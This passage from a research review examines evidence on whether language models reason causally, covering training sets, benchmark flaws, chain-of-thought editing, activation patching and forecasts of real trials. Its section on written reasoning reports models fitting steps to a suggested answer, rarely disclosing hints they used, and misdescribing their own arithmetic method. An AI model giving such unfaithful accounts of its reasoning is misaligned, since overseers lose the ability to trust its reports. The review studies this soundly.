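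The task covers only half of intervention prediction. Vashishtha and colleagues define X as irrelevant to Y given Z if changing X makes no difference to Y while Z is held fixed. In their transitivity experiments, they always left Z empty. The model therefore had to follow arrows in the causal graph but never delete one, and no example resembled the smoker whose tar level is held constant.

They also taught models d-separation, a rule for determining from a graph which variables are independent once the values of others are known. This is harder because learning the value of a common effect can make its causes dependent. On branched graphs, the best small model scored 0.70 with five variables and 0.52 with 12, the latter about the same as guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model performed at chance before fine-tuning, but scored 0.80 and 0.67 after fine-tuning on the same kind of examples.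 Its earlier training evidently gave it an advantage over the small model.

The fine-tuned Llama models also improved on other researchers' tests, though by less than the paper's introduction suggests. On the yes/no d-separation questions in the CLEAR benchmark, the results table shows the score rising from 60% to 70%, but the introduction gives the starting score as 30%. All the scores in the table fit a test of 30 questions, in which case the gain would be three more correct answers.

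On Corr2Cause, training on transitivity raised F1 from 0.18 to 0.37, only slightly above the 0.34 scored by the template rule that ignores the correlations. The gain could come from real inference, but F1 alone can't rule out a better match to the templates.

### Practising on generated questions

In 2026, several groups trained larger models on questions from causal simulators. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) introduced CauGym, a training set with seven types of question about interventions and counterfactuals. The researchers used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had derived from its R1 reasoning model. With the best training method, the model scored 93.5% on the CaLM benchmark, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3.

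CaLM was not an independent test, because Chen and colleagues copied its method of generating questions to make their training data. They therefore altered the test questions in several ways. One version reworded them, another left out the instruction that names the type of effect to calculate, and a third used only questions that require adjusting for a confounder. The accuracies, in percent, were:

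| Model | CaLM | Reworded | Type of effect not named | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a short warm-up | 51.0 | 47.0 | 33.9 | 39.2 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 70.2 | 62.2 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
| Online reinforcement learning, average of two methods | 92.8 | 85.7 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no extra training | 57.0 | 65.2 | 37.5 | 40.7 |

The third column of scores is the most informative. The model that imitated worked solutions lost 31 points when the question no longer named the effect, so it had relied heavily on that label to choose a formula. The models trained with online reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own solutions when the final answer is right, lost only three points. They had apparently learned to identify the calculation from the question itself. All of these tests use the same seven types of question, so they provide little evidence about transfer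 to anything else.

The comparison with o3 is also doubtful, because the answer to Chen and colleagues' printed example is wrong. In an invented world, the probability of a high value of "appearance" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, a high value would have been more likely if congestion had been high. It would have been less likely, but the answer key lists "yes" and a difference of 0.3847, which comes from subtracting the two probabilities in the wrong order for this question.

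If the test contains the same fault, a model that reasons correctly will lose points, and training on the same templates will teach a model to follow the answer key's convention. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the best trained model scored 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the reworded questions than on the originals, which also suggests that some of the original wording was a problem.

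### Transfer to other benchmarks

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, provide a better test of transfer. Their own training set, UniCo, has 66,603 examples of 18 types of question from all three levels of the ladder. The questions come in symbols, Python code and ordinary language, and the graphs have 3 to 10 variables. The researchers trained models on UniCo, CauGym or CDCR, a set that other researchers had made from CLadder questions, and tested them on seven existing benchmarks. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

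| Added training | CaLM | CLadder | ExecCF (code) | Corr2Cause | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 74.9 | 60.1 | 33.0 | 59.6 |
| CDCR | 51.6 | 82.7 | 36.6 | 40.1 | 56.2 |
| CauGym | 67.1 | 76.7 | 69.6 | 38.1 | 63.3 |
| UniCo | 73.9 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 42.5 | 68.7 |

Training on CDCR raised the score on CLadder, the source of CDCR, but lowered the average score, so testing on CLadder alone would have made the training look successful. The small gain from CauGym does not fairly represent Chen and colleagues' best model, because Dai and colleagues used CauGym with imitation, the method that had made models depend on the label.

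UniCo's gains were broader, but they may not all come from better causal reasoning. On UniCo's own test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 63% for the average effect of an intervention, but it also rose from 40% to 68% for the plain probability of a variable, which involves no intervention. Much of the training may have improved how the model handles long probability calculations. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu et al., 2026) found direct signs of this in models trained with rewards for correct answers. The models became better at summing over unknown variables and made fewer errors in intermediate probabilities, but only if they were competent enough before the training.

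UniCo's worked solutions also came from three larger models, so the smaller models trained on them may have learned general habits of careful calculation. A control group of small models could train on equally long probability problems with no causal content, solved by the same larger models. Only an advantage over that group could clearly be attributed to the causal content of UniCo's training data.

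Dai and colleagues checked for a shortcut that most test makers overlook. In some intervention questions, such as the chain version of the barometer example, seeing and doing give the same result, so a model that confuses the two can still answer correctly. Before filtering, 57.9% of UniCo's intervention and counterfactual questions had an easier solution from a lower level of the ladder. Filtering reduced this to 37.9%. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B solved 29.3% of the questions with an easier solution and 17.1% of the rest.

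Transfer between question forms was limited in their smaller experiments, which used 5,000 examples each. Training Qwen3-4B on questions in only one form, such as code, raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that form but only 7.6 on the other two. A model that had learned an abstract method and could read all three forms equally well should have gained about as much on each. Either the method stayed partly tied to the form used in training, or the model had trouble extracting the causal system from questions in an unfamiliar form.

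In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) got better transfer by training on code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on Python programs that represent SCMs with up to ten variables, all with meaningless four-letter names. An intervention in such a program replaces the line that calculates a variable. To limit lucky guesses, they required the model to predict every variable.

After this training, the model did better on systems with medical terms, whether the prompt presented them as code or in ordinary language. When the medical systems were in ordinary language, training on nonsense code worked better than training on nonsense prose, and training on both worked best. The model also improved on outside systems that the researchers had converted to code, but it improved less on word problems that only partly specified the system.

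Memorised medical facts can't explain these gains, because the training contained none. Astorga and colleagues trained the model on its own correct attempts, so it didn't copy a stronger model's solutions either. But every prompt supplied the full causal system, so the model learned to simulate a system accurately, not to discover one. Astorga and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee that a model has acquired causal mechanisms that hold in every setting.

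### From small networks to general models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network, though small, is a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a causal model and a method for using it. It does not show that any particular chatbot has learned such a model and method, and Butkus lists the extension to real-world language models as an open question.

The network's training text differed from web text in ways that made the task easier. Every system had its own label, every string about it was accurate apart from the noise, and a special token marked each intervention. Ordinary text uses the same name for different things, contains contradictions, and often leaves readers to infer whether someone intervened or only observed. Few real systems have thousands of reports of what happened when someone set one of their variables.

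However, a general model has two advantages over the small network. Its training text includes explanations of causal reasoning as well as facts and data, and it can write out intermediate steps. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to follow causal graphs from imperfect demonstrations of the same rules on the web. Nobody has tested that directly, but Llama outperformed their small model on d-separation, which is consistent with the idea that broad training teaches useful parts of causal reasoning.

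Like the successes, the failures are hard to generalize. A 67-million-parameter model's trouble with 12 variables is not evidence of how a model thousands of times larger would do, and GPT-4 already did much better on the same transitivity questions. When a model fine-tuned on one invented world has difficulty with new chains, this may also reflect how hard it is to add knowledge to an already trained model. The same model might have no trouble if the prompt described the world.

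Lessons about test design carry over better because they concern the data rather than the model's size. A training set with only forward chains rewards the order-of-mention shortcut in any model that can detect it, and naming an effect lets any model match its name to a formula.

Researchers could use an open model to run an experiment between these extremes. They could add reports of experiments on invented systems to the text for its main training, as Feng and colleagues added statements about "blaonge" during later training. The reports would include worked predictions for some systems and only the experimental results for others. If the model predicted the effects of new interventions equally well for both groups, Butkus and Kriegeskorte's result would hold for a general language model trained mostly on ordinary text.

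## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activity

Testers who rename variables, search the training text or train a model on invented systems still have to infer how the model reached its answers. They can also examine the process itself, because many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can record its activations. Just reading the chain of thought or the activations can be misleading, so the better tests change a written step or an activation and check whether the answer changes.

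### A correct chain of thought can come after the answer

Suppose a model is asked whether smoking still affects cancer when someone holds tar fixed. It writes that the intervention cuts the arrow from smoking to tar and that no other path leads to cancer, so the answer is no. Every step is right, but a model that had picked "no" because the question resembled a trick question could have written the same steps to justify its answer.

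*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a graph of the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A to distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer directly, and the written steps have no effect on it. C and A can agree perfectly in both cases, so finding out whether A depends on C requires intervening on C, not just reading it.

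Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, documented a case in which a model fitted its written steps to an answer it had been given. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which it had found by working backwards from 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote steps that led to those instead. When the calculation needed only the square root of 64, the model wrote that the root was 8 whatever answer they suggested.

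Models seldom disclose this kind of influence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which reasoning models disclosed a hint in only 1–20% of the cases where they had used one.

### Editing the steps

Researchers have edited chains of thought since at least 2023, when Lanham and others cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), cutting the chain short tests whether the model needs its steps, while inserting an error tests whether incorrect steps constrain what follows. The study's main conclusion is that the difficulty of the task shapes the causal role of the steps. That makes sense, because a model that can answer an easy question immediately doesn't need the steps it writes. A strong model probably needs no written steps for a graph of three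 variables, so a test of its written causal reasoning should use larger graphs.

The largest experiment of this kind comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and only problems that all nine had already solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's own chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits:

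- They paraphrased the whole chain, or added a correct step written by another model.
- They inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- They added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of a chain about an unrelated topic.

The model then continued from the edited chain eight times. The researchers counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

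Most of the models were almost perfectly robust to most of the edits, but the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was robust on only 65.3% of problems after edits at the 30% point. Some of its failures may not have been caused by the edits, since a model that has solved a problem once might not solve it in five of eight new attempts, even without edits.

### Repaired or ignored?

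If a model gives the right answer after a false step in its written reasoning, it may have detected the error and corrected it, which suggests that it was following its own reasoning closely. Or the false step may have had no effect because the model already had the answer.

In one clear example of repair, the problem asked for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. A 14-billion-parameter model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right", returned to the question and restated the correct relation, which gives 500 + N = 9N − 12 and so N = 64.

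More generally, about 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The researchers also tested whether doubt helps by adding the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. This raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated chain at the 10% point, but never by much more than one percentage point when the edit was a wrong step or an invented fact. Adding "Wait" may therefore be better at returning a model to its topic than at exposing an error, although the scores had little room to rise.

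Paraphrasing the written reasoning lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it kept the content. It removed hesitant phrases, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Most of them also wrote much less. The text evidently had some effect on the models, but written reasoning can affect how long a model works without supplying the answer.

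When QwQ-32B, a stronger model, continued the smallest model's edited chains, it was robust on 97.1% of problems. The smallest model was robust on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains. Robustness depended mainly on which model continued the chain. This result also fits either explanation, because a strong model could have repaired the chain or solved the problem again.

The position of the edit matters too. Except when they paraphrased, von Recum and colleagues changed only the last step before the cut, so an edit at the 90% point left most of a correct solution in place. Steps near the end may also have little influence on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports an experiment in which corrupting individual steps no longer affected the answer after 70–85% of the chain.

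*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) strictly defines a perfect step-by-step reasoner as one that depends only on the written step, not on the original question. Such a model would follow a false step to a wrong answer. A model that checked the step against the question and corrected it would not meet the definition, although most people would consider it the better reasoner.

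Comparing two conditions would separate some of these cases. In one, the model has to answer immediately after the false step, and in the other it may keep writing:

| How the model works | Answer at once | Answer after more writing |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its steps without checking them | Wrong | Wrong |
| Follows its steps, and repairs errors in writing | Wrong | Right |
| Had the answer beforehand | Right | Right |
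| Notices the error without writing anything | Right | Right |

The last two rows are identical, so a tester cannot tell them apart with this kind of edit to the text and has to look inside the model.

### Probing and patching

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's decoders were probes, which are classifiers that can read a fact from a model's activations even if the model does not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Pearl's ladder to interpretability methods. It treats probing as evidence about association, and changing an activation and measuring the effect as evidence about intervention.

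The difference has practical consequences. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a November study, found that ordinary probes can favour patterns that the model does not rely on. One of its tests used Llama-2-7B and people's birth years. Let a be the model's activations for someone born in the 1920s, b its activations for someone born in the 1980s, and v a direction (of length 1) that a probe has linked to birth year. The test replaces a with:

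a + (v·b − v·a)v

This changes only the component of a along v. If the model uses v for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. If the prediction does not change, the probe has found a pattern that correlates with birth year but does not affect the answer.

Activation patching is the general form of this test. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's.

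Lindsey and colleagues used a version of it on an unfinished sentence that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly wrote "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers built a more readable copy of the model, made of about 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

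They then tested this account on the original model. They used a second prompt, about Oakland, to find the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced that answer. The model must have applied a general step from states to capitals, using whichever state the researchers supplied.

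The same analysis also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was therefore using an inference and a shortcut at once, so a yes-or-no answer to whether it "really" reasons would obscure part of what it did.

Later experiments suggest that the intermediate step also occurs with other prompts and in other models. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 100 questions of this form about US states and countries. Their automated method found features for the intermediate place in 97 of the questions. Suppressing those features made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even on questions that the model had got wrong. *ADAG* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, "Austin" had a probability of 53% when the researchers steered a group of neurons labelled "Dallas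 Texas", compared with about 96% when they steered several less relevant groups.

Models may handle longer questions differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions that chain up to four facts in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. If a model resolved one fact after another, the intermediate answers should become readable in earlier layers than the final one. That held for two facts. With four, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls many related facts early, including likely final answers, and selects among them later. The order in which answers become readable is only observational evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a model follows a chain of four causal arrows the way it handles Dallas and Texas.

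Their data also show that a model can fail to combine facts it has learned. Llama 3 had learned both facts needed for 1,029 of the two-step questions, but answered 420 of those questions wrongly.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

The Dallas experiment found recognisable steps in a sensible order. In arithmetic, a model can answer correctly without using either a general procedure or a stored answer.

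In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 3 8B and three other models as they completed short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced activations with those from other sums, such as 21 + 17, to find the parts of the model that affected the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to compute the answer.

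Many of these neurons followed narrow rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded to properties such as the first number being even. Each neuron made certain answers slightly more likely, and together they favoured the right one, 158, though none computed it alone. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a middle ground between an algorithm and memorisation.

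Partial rules can still give exact answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating a total near 92 on one path and working out on another that the last digit was 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, a correct method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

A model could handle causal graphs similarly, by combining partial rules like those that score well on the 22 items of Kasetty and colleagues. The arithmetic result shows that finding no memorised answer is not enough to establish a general procedure, but it does not show that models answer causal questions by combining partial rules. The result also comes from older models answering in a single step, whereas a current model can write out a calculation or run a program.

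### Few internal studies of interventions

No published study seems to have traced how a general-purpose model answers a question about an intervention on a stated causal graph. The closest work is by Ding and Zhang, who used a probe to read the right answer from the internal activity of models that gave the wrong one.

They also found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that separated questions about whether one thing causes another from the same questions with cause and effect reversed. Removing that direction from the activations eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's responses to the two versions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting the activations along the direction did not reliably change the model's answers.

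Copying in the entire state from a matched commonsense question did more, correcting 24 of 42 wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers copied the state at layer 27 of 28, where the model has almost finished choosing its next word. The copied state may have carried over the other question's answer. Any copied state that switched the answer also counted as a correction, since all 42 original answers were wrong and the choice was between yes and no.

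Changing the question format was more informative. Qwen2.5-7B answered 26% of the anti-commonsense items correctly when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% when asked to choose between the two causal directions. The information was therefore available to the model as well as to the probe.

The part of Ding and Zhang's work closest to interventions used prompts that reported the same observations and differed only in what they reported about an intervention. The model had to decide whether one variable directly caused another. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered all of these correctly. But when the researchers left such prompts out of the probe's training, the probe was right on only 8% of the direct-cause cases, while the model's own answers were still all correct. The probe had therefore not captured what the model was using in a general form. The task is also the reverse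 of intervention prediction, because the model uses information about an intervention to infer a causal link. Ding and Zhang state that they have not identified a causal circuit.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) controlled better for wording. Qwen2.5-7B read records of actions and their results, with neutral names shuffled for each record. A probe trained on 12 families of systems still recovered substantial information about the mechanisms in six new families. But the researchers did not change the activations, so the probe cannot show whether the model used that information.

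Patching has made more progress with ordinary graphs, whose links have no causal meaning. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a language model read long sequences of steps through a network shaped like a ring or a grid. Copying activations from prompts for one shape into prompts for the other changed the next steps it predicted, including steps along links that had not appeared in the prompt. So the model had formed some representation of the overall shape and used it. Nobody has yet shown that a model changes such a representation when the prompt describes an intervention.

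### What a decisive result would look like

The necessary experiment would combine the Dallas swap with a stated causal graph. Suppose a prompt describes the chain advertising → smoking → tar → cancer, with invented names in place of these words. The tester finds the activations that represent the arrow from smoking to tar by comparing prompts that state the arrow with prompts that do not. If the model handles an intervention by deleting arrows, those activations should weaken when the prompt describes someone setting the tar level, but not when it describes someone only measuring it.

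The tester then puts the pattern back while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the pattern works as an arrow, the answers should change as follows:

| Question | No intervention | Someone sets tar | Someone sets tar, but the tester restores the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does smoking affect cancer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does advertising affect cancer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does tar affect cancer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
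| Does cancer affect smoking? | No | No | No |

The question about advertising matters most because the edit concerns only smoking and tar, so a changed answer would mean that the model had followed the restored arrow as part of a longer path. The last question tests whether the edit merely makes the model more likely to answer yes. Inserting a random pattern of the same size should not change any of the answers, and removing the real pattern when nobody has intervened should change the first two answers to no.

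A graph with a second path from smoking to cancer would be a further check. Setting the value of tar should still weaken the arrow into tar, but the answer about smoking should stay yes.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that patching measures a contribution under one setup and does not reveal a model's whole algorithm. A model might keep the full graph and mark tar as fixed instead of deleting an arrow, and the tester would then need to find and remove the mark. A reasoning model might also write that tar no longer depends on smoking and use that sentence later. The tester would then have to edit the sentence and the activations together, because a model that lost only one could recover the deletion from the other.

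## Predicting the results of real experiments

A model that predicts the result of a trial of a savings scheme or a new drug gets no causal graph, so it has to rely on background knowledge about people, money or medicine. Using that knowledge is legitimate, as is using the results of similar trials. The test is invalid only if the model repeats a memorised result of the trial itself.

The condition that a model's training data contain nothing from the experiment it is asked to predict goes back at least to *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023). Otherwise, the model might simply repeat what it had read. The paper acknowledges that this condition is hard to enforce when someone else trained the model on vast amounts of text. Testers therefore look for experiments whose results came out after training ended, much as others wrote questions from later news.

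### What a forecast has to beat

Suppose a tester asks whether the treatment worked in each of 100 trials, and it did in 80 of them. Someone who knows nothing about the trials can answer "yes" every time and be right 80% of the time.

| Forecaster | Right on the 80 that worked | Right on the 20 that failed | Accuracy | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
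| Model A | 70 | 15 | 85% | 81% |
| Model B | 62 | 16 | 78% | 79% |

Model A correctly predicted 15 of the 20 failures, although its 85% accuracy is only slightly higher than always saying yes would give. Model B is far better than the person who knows nothing at telling treatments that work from those that don't, even though its overall accuracy is lower.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. This figure is hard to interpret without a majority baseline. The experiments were also already published, so the model may have read some of the results.

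Knowing the usual direction of an effect helps less with predicting interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and others repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. We would expect this gap if GPT-4's answers mostly reflected the usual directions of effects. But interactions are also harder to detect in real data, so some of the original interaction findings may have been wrong.

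When the forecast is a number, testers often report its correlation with the measured effects, but a forecaster who knows little can also get a high correlation. Suppose two messages arguing for a policy change support for it by 8 and 2 points, and two arguing against it change support by −2 and −8 points. A forecaster who knows only that people move towards the argument they read might predict 5, 5, −5 and −5. The correlation would be 0.86, even though the forecaster can't tell a strong message from a weak one.

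Correlation also ignores scale. Someone who forecast double every true effect would have a correlation of 1, but their errors would be as large as if they had always forecast zero.

A better-informed baseline is the average effect of earlier treatments of the same type. If text reminders have raised clinic attendance by 3 points on average, a model improves on this baseline only if its forecasts for new reminders are more accurate than predicting 3 points every time. Human experts are another useful standard, especially when the tester averages their forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel out. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared models with experts on a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87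 with the measured effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Because this was a single experiment, GPT-4's small lead over the experts is little evidence that it forecasts better than they do, but its lead over GPT-3.5 is very large.

### Simulated survey respondents

The best-known study of this kind is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants.

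They did not ask GPT-4 for the effects directly. They gave it a description of an imaginary respondent, the message that one group of participants had read and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many respondents and for each experimental condition. The forecast was the difference between the average simulated answers:

forecast effect = average answer with the treatment − average answer without it

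GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. For studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90.

GPT-4 can't have recalled unpublished results, so recall doesn't explain the 0.90. The higher figure doesn't show that memory was no help on the published studies, because the two groups contain different experiments and the unpublished ones may have been easier to predict. It also doesn't rule out a shortcut in which GPT-4 predicts each effect from the direction the message argues. The comparison with human forecasters partly addresses this, since people can also see which way a message argues.

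In a commentary on the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Steve Bickley of the QUT School of Economics and Finance points out that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. If every estimate had been exactly double, forecasting zero would have produced equally large errors. The forecasts would still be useful for choosing between messages, and researchers could correct them by dividing by the factor once earlier experiments had established it.

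Survey experiments also suit a language model unusually well because both the treatment and the response are text, so the model can read exactly what the participants read. With a cash payment or a new teacher, it can read only a description of the treatment. The same team later added 15 very large studies with 606 effects, where the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

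### BrainBench

Neuroscience experiments include drugs, lesions and altered genes, so predicting their results tests knowledge of biological interventions as well as opinions. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, which uses abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote the results in 200 of them, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, and left the background and methods unchanged. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

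The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each abstract's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

PPL = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

The researchers counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. The human score rose to 66.2% when the researchers kept only the answers from the fifth of experts who knew most about each item.

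To check for memorisation, Luo and colleagues compared a model's perplexity on a text with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If a passage has low perplexity but compresses poorly, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

This check is weaker than it sounds. For some models, the researchers knew which articles were in the training data, and those articles scored much the same as articles that weren't. The check can therefore detect a speech that appeared many times in the training data, but not an abstract that appeared once. Luo and colleagues instead interpret the similar scores as a sign that models store scientific articles as general patterns.

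Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early results had more time to end up in training data. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience literature that excluded preprints and the test items, and it still beat the experts.

A shortcut could also have produced the scores, because the people who rewrote the results may have left traces in the wording. Luo and colleagues tested this with a partial-input baseline, showing the models only the sentences that differed. The models did much worse, so they must have used the rest of the abstract. However, researchers write an abstract's background after they know the result, and they probably choose background that leads up to it, which gives the models a hint that a forecaster looking at a planned experiment would not have.

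In a follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters on 20 years of neuroscience articles, either as written or with every character in reverse order. On BrainBench, the smallest models matched the experts and the largest beat them, and training on reversed text didn't lower the scores. Luo et al. conclude that language models are general learners of patterns. Reversed articles contain the same findings as ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't show which patterns the models learned. But such small models can do very little explicit reasoning, so a good score on BrainBench probably doesn't require any.

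### Forecasts from trial registrations

Many economists register a trial in a public database before running it, listing the treatment, outcomes and planned analysis. These registrations avoid BrainBench's problem because the researchers wrote them without knowing the result. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave registrations to models up to GPT-6 Astra and asked the models to predict the size of each effect.

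Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the registrations alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Separate steps then extracted results from the finished papers and matched them to the questions. Of the 14,103 questions, 1,459 from 36 papers were kept. The rest were dropped, mainly because many planned comparisons had no single matching number in the paper. The models forecast without web search, and each was scored only on papers whose results first became public after its training data ended. GPT-6 Astra was therefore scored on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

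Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome and averaged the squared errors, giving each paper equal weight. Even a perfect forecaster would have some error on this measure, because a trial's reported effect differs by chance from the true one. Where papers gave a standard error (SE), Vivalt therefore also calculated an adjusted score:

adjusted error = weighted average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²]

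These are some of the results for papers since May 2026. The adjusted scores cover 538 of the questions:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from using the average effect as the forecast, or 55% lower after the adjustment. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. The forecasts were also on roughly the right scale, unlike GPT-4's in the survey experiments. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. Its predicted ranges were informative, as effects with wider ranges were harder to forecast. Opus 4.6 already showed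 most of the improvement over GPT-5.1, and the differences among the later models are small.

The average in the table comes from unrelated trials rather than trials of the same type of treatment. To compare Astra with the average for each type, Vivalt used an older collection of trials covering 47 combinations of treatment and outcome. Predicting each study from the others of its type gave a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's on the new papers. But always forecasting zero for the new papers gives an error of only 0.040, so their effects must be much smaller or more uniform. The older collection therefore can't show that Astra beats the average for a type of treatment. Testing that would require collecting earlier trials similar to each of the 21 new ones and forecasting from those.

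Vivalt took more precautions against leaked results than most testers do. Vivalt excluded papers if any finding from the experiment had appeared publicly before the model's test period began, and also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the study but some for the excluded papers, so the question could catch at least some cases. As a further check, Vivalt dropped the papers with the most accurate forecasts, since a leaked result would produce a suspiciously good forecast.

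All of this still depends on the training dates that companies report, because Vivalt collected the forecasts after the results were out. If testers register a forecast before a trial collects any data, they don't need to rely on those dates, because there is no result to leak into the training data. Public databases already list many trials that have not started, so testers could record forecasts for them now. The drawback is that by the end of a two-year trial, the model that made the forecast would be long out of date.

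### Designing the study instead of forecasting the result

Two benchmarks from 2026 use real studies but mainly test whether models can work out how to measure an intervention's effect. *InterveneBench*, from March, takes its study-design tasks from 744 peer-reviewed studies of policies such as tax reforms and health insurance schemes. A separate model grades each proposed design against the published one. Of the 45 points, 30 are for the method, the definition of the policy variable and the choice of groups to compare. Only 3 are for the direction of the effect and the mechanism behind it, so the total score is almost no evidence of how well a model forecasts effects.

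To limit contamination, the researchers set aside the 74 studies published in 2025. GPT-5.1 had the best score on these of any model working alone, 0.578 out of 1, but it scored 0.746 on the 670 older studies:

| Part of the answer | 2025 studies | Older studies |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| Policy variable | 0.656 | 0.828 |
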